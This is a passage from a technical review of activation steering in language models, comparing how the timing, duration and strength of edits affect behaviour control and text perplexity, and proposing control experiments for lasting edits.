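A held linear controller can make this better or worse, because its push depends on the current activation. Suppose $\phi = 0.9$ and the controller adds $0.15\,s_t$ at each token. The movement then grows by 5% per token and is about 11 times as large after 50 tokens. If the controller subtracts $0.15\,s_t$ instead, the movement shrinks by a quarter per token. A-LQR's edits include a subtractive correction of this kind.

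The equation assumes that $\phi$ is fixed and below 1, so a constant vector can never cause unlimited growth under the equation. Real text may behave differently once it starts to repeat itself. The equation also combines two ways an edit can have a lasting effect, through altered activations that later tokens attend to and through the words the model has already written.

### Measurements of timing and duration

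Eshraghi and colleagues tested the timing of edits by keeping the vector and its strength fixed and varying which tokens received it. One method chose tokens at random, while another, CFP, chose those whose activations were furthest from the target behaviour. A third, CLABS, also took recent tokens into account, so that a long drift away from the target led to more edits than a brief one. The table gives the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B's answers with the edit against toxicity.

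| Share of tokens edited | Random | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

Perplexity rose from 23.0 without edits to 41.2 with an edit at every token. The damage did not depend only on the number of edits. Well-timed edits also had more effect on behaviour. With the fewest edits, CFP and CLABS changed the intended behaviour two to three times as much as random timing did.

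The paper states that displacement accumulates over a sequence, but these figures do not show this because they are averages over whole answers. If every edit did the same damage independently, editing a random half of the tokens would cause half of the total rise in log-perplexity. The measured share is 47%, so there is no sign of runaway growth. Displacement could still accumulate, because the linear equation also predicts that average displacement is proportional to the share of tokens edited. All the runs also used corrections that limit the damage, including a penalty on repetition. Measuring text quality at the 10th, 50th and 200th token under a constant edit would be a more direct test.

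CFP's advantage also has two possible explanations. It may prevent accumulation by leaving the model alone when it is already close to the target, or it may only avoid the tokens where a single edit does the most harm. Memory of recent tokens did little to improve the answers. CLABS had slightly lower perplexity, but CFP's answers won at least as often as CLABS's in all six comparisons with the unedited model.

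Zhu and Zhu varied how long an edit lasts and how strong it is. Their edits started at the last token of the prompt and continued for one token, five tokens or the whole answer. They tested four models, two steering methods and five behaviours, and used separate questions to measure knowledge or mathematical accuracy.

Editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of a constant edit and did less harm to the model's other abilities. In one example, editing only the last token of a prompt containing a dangerous request led the model to begin with "Sorry" and then continue refusing without further edits. Brief edits also affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. However, the constant edit sometimes gave stronger control. The additive edits used only four strengths, each ten times the one before, so the best strength for a given duration may lie between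 them.

Zhu and Zhu also derive when one strong edit can replace several weak ones. A later token takes in earlier tokens in proportion to its attention weights $a_i$. Adding $\lambda r$ at a set of positions $S$ has about the same effect on one attention operation as adding $\beta r$ at a single position $j$, if

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If ten positions receive equal attention, an edit at one position must be ten times as strong to match the effect of editing all ten. The match is exact only if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged, and it doesn't account for how the edits affect the words the model generates.

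Other work has varied timing in different ways. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes an edit that starts strong and fades, to avoid the problems of constant steering in multi-step reasoning. Zhu and Zhu compared brief edits with two fading schedules and found that the brief ones remained competitive. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, tried edits at different positions in the prompt and the answer. It reports mostly small increases in perplexity, but in one setting text quality collapsed.

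If a brief edit is enough to start a refusal, one might also be enough to send the ant towards blue. Kobayashi and colleagues could test this by removing each edit a few steps after it starts. A task with several stages would still need a new edit at each stage, and Zhu and Zhu leave such tasks to future work.

### Controls for a lasting edit

Five controls would help to establish that a lasting edit works for the reason its designers give.

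- **A random edit of equal size** shows whether any disturbance would do. In the earlier grid experiment with gpt-oss-20b, for instance, targeted and random vectors both succeeded 3.6% of the time. For a linear controller, researchers should scale the random matrix so that it changes the activations by the same average amount.
- **Shuffled timing** keeps the edits and their durations but moves them to other points in the sequence. If performance stays the same, the switching rule adds nothing.
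- **A constant edit** shows whether switching is necessary at all. An edit that lasts for only one step would show whether holding is necessary.
- **An equally informed text prompt** gives the model the same information at the same moments.
- **Measures of unrelated abilities** reveal side effects that the main task does not register.

The next table shows how far the main comparisons in three of the evaluations cover these controls.

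| Control | Yang and colleagues | Eshraghi and colleagues | Zhu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit | Vector from randomly labelled examples | No | No |
| Changed timing | No | Random tokens | Different durations |
| Constant edit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text prompt | Two kinds | Yes | Yes |
| Other abilities | Eleven measures | Instruction following and text quality | Knowledge and mathematics |

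SteerScope multiplies its random vector by the same range of values as the real ones, so the edits are equal in size only if the vectors have the same length. Eshraghi and colleagues choose each token independently in their random condition, so it tests which tokens matter but does not preserve how long an edit is held. SteerScope is not well suited to detecting harm that builds up over time, because five of its eleven side-effect measures compare the probabilities of given answers without generating text, and the responses it scores for relevance and fluency have at most 128 tokens.

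None of these evaluations tests a controller that keeps one edit active until a learned rule ends it, then chooses another. Such a test would be fairly easy to run in the colour-visiting environments. Researchers could replace a learned matrix with a random one of equal effect, or switch edits at different steps, and count the completed subgoals. To measure side effects, they could compare how often the ant's body leaves its permitted height range with and without the edits.
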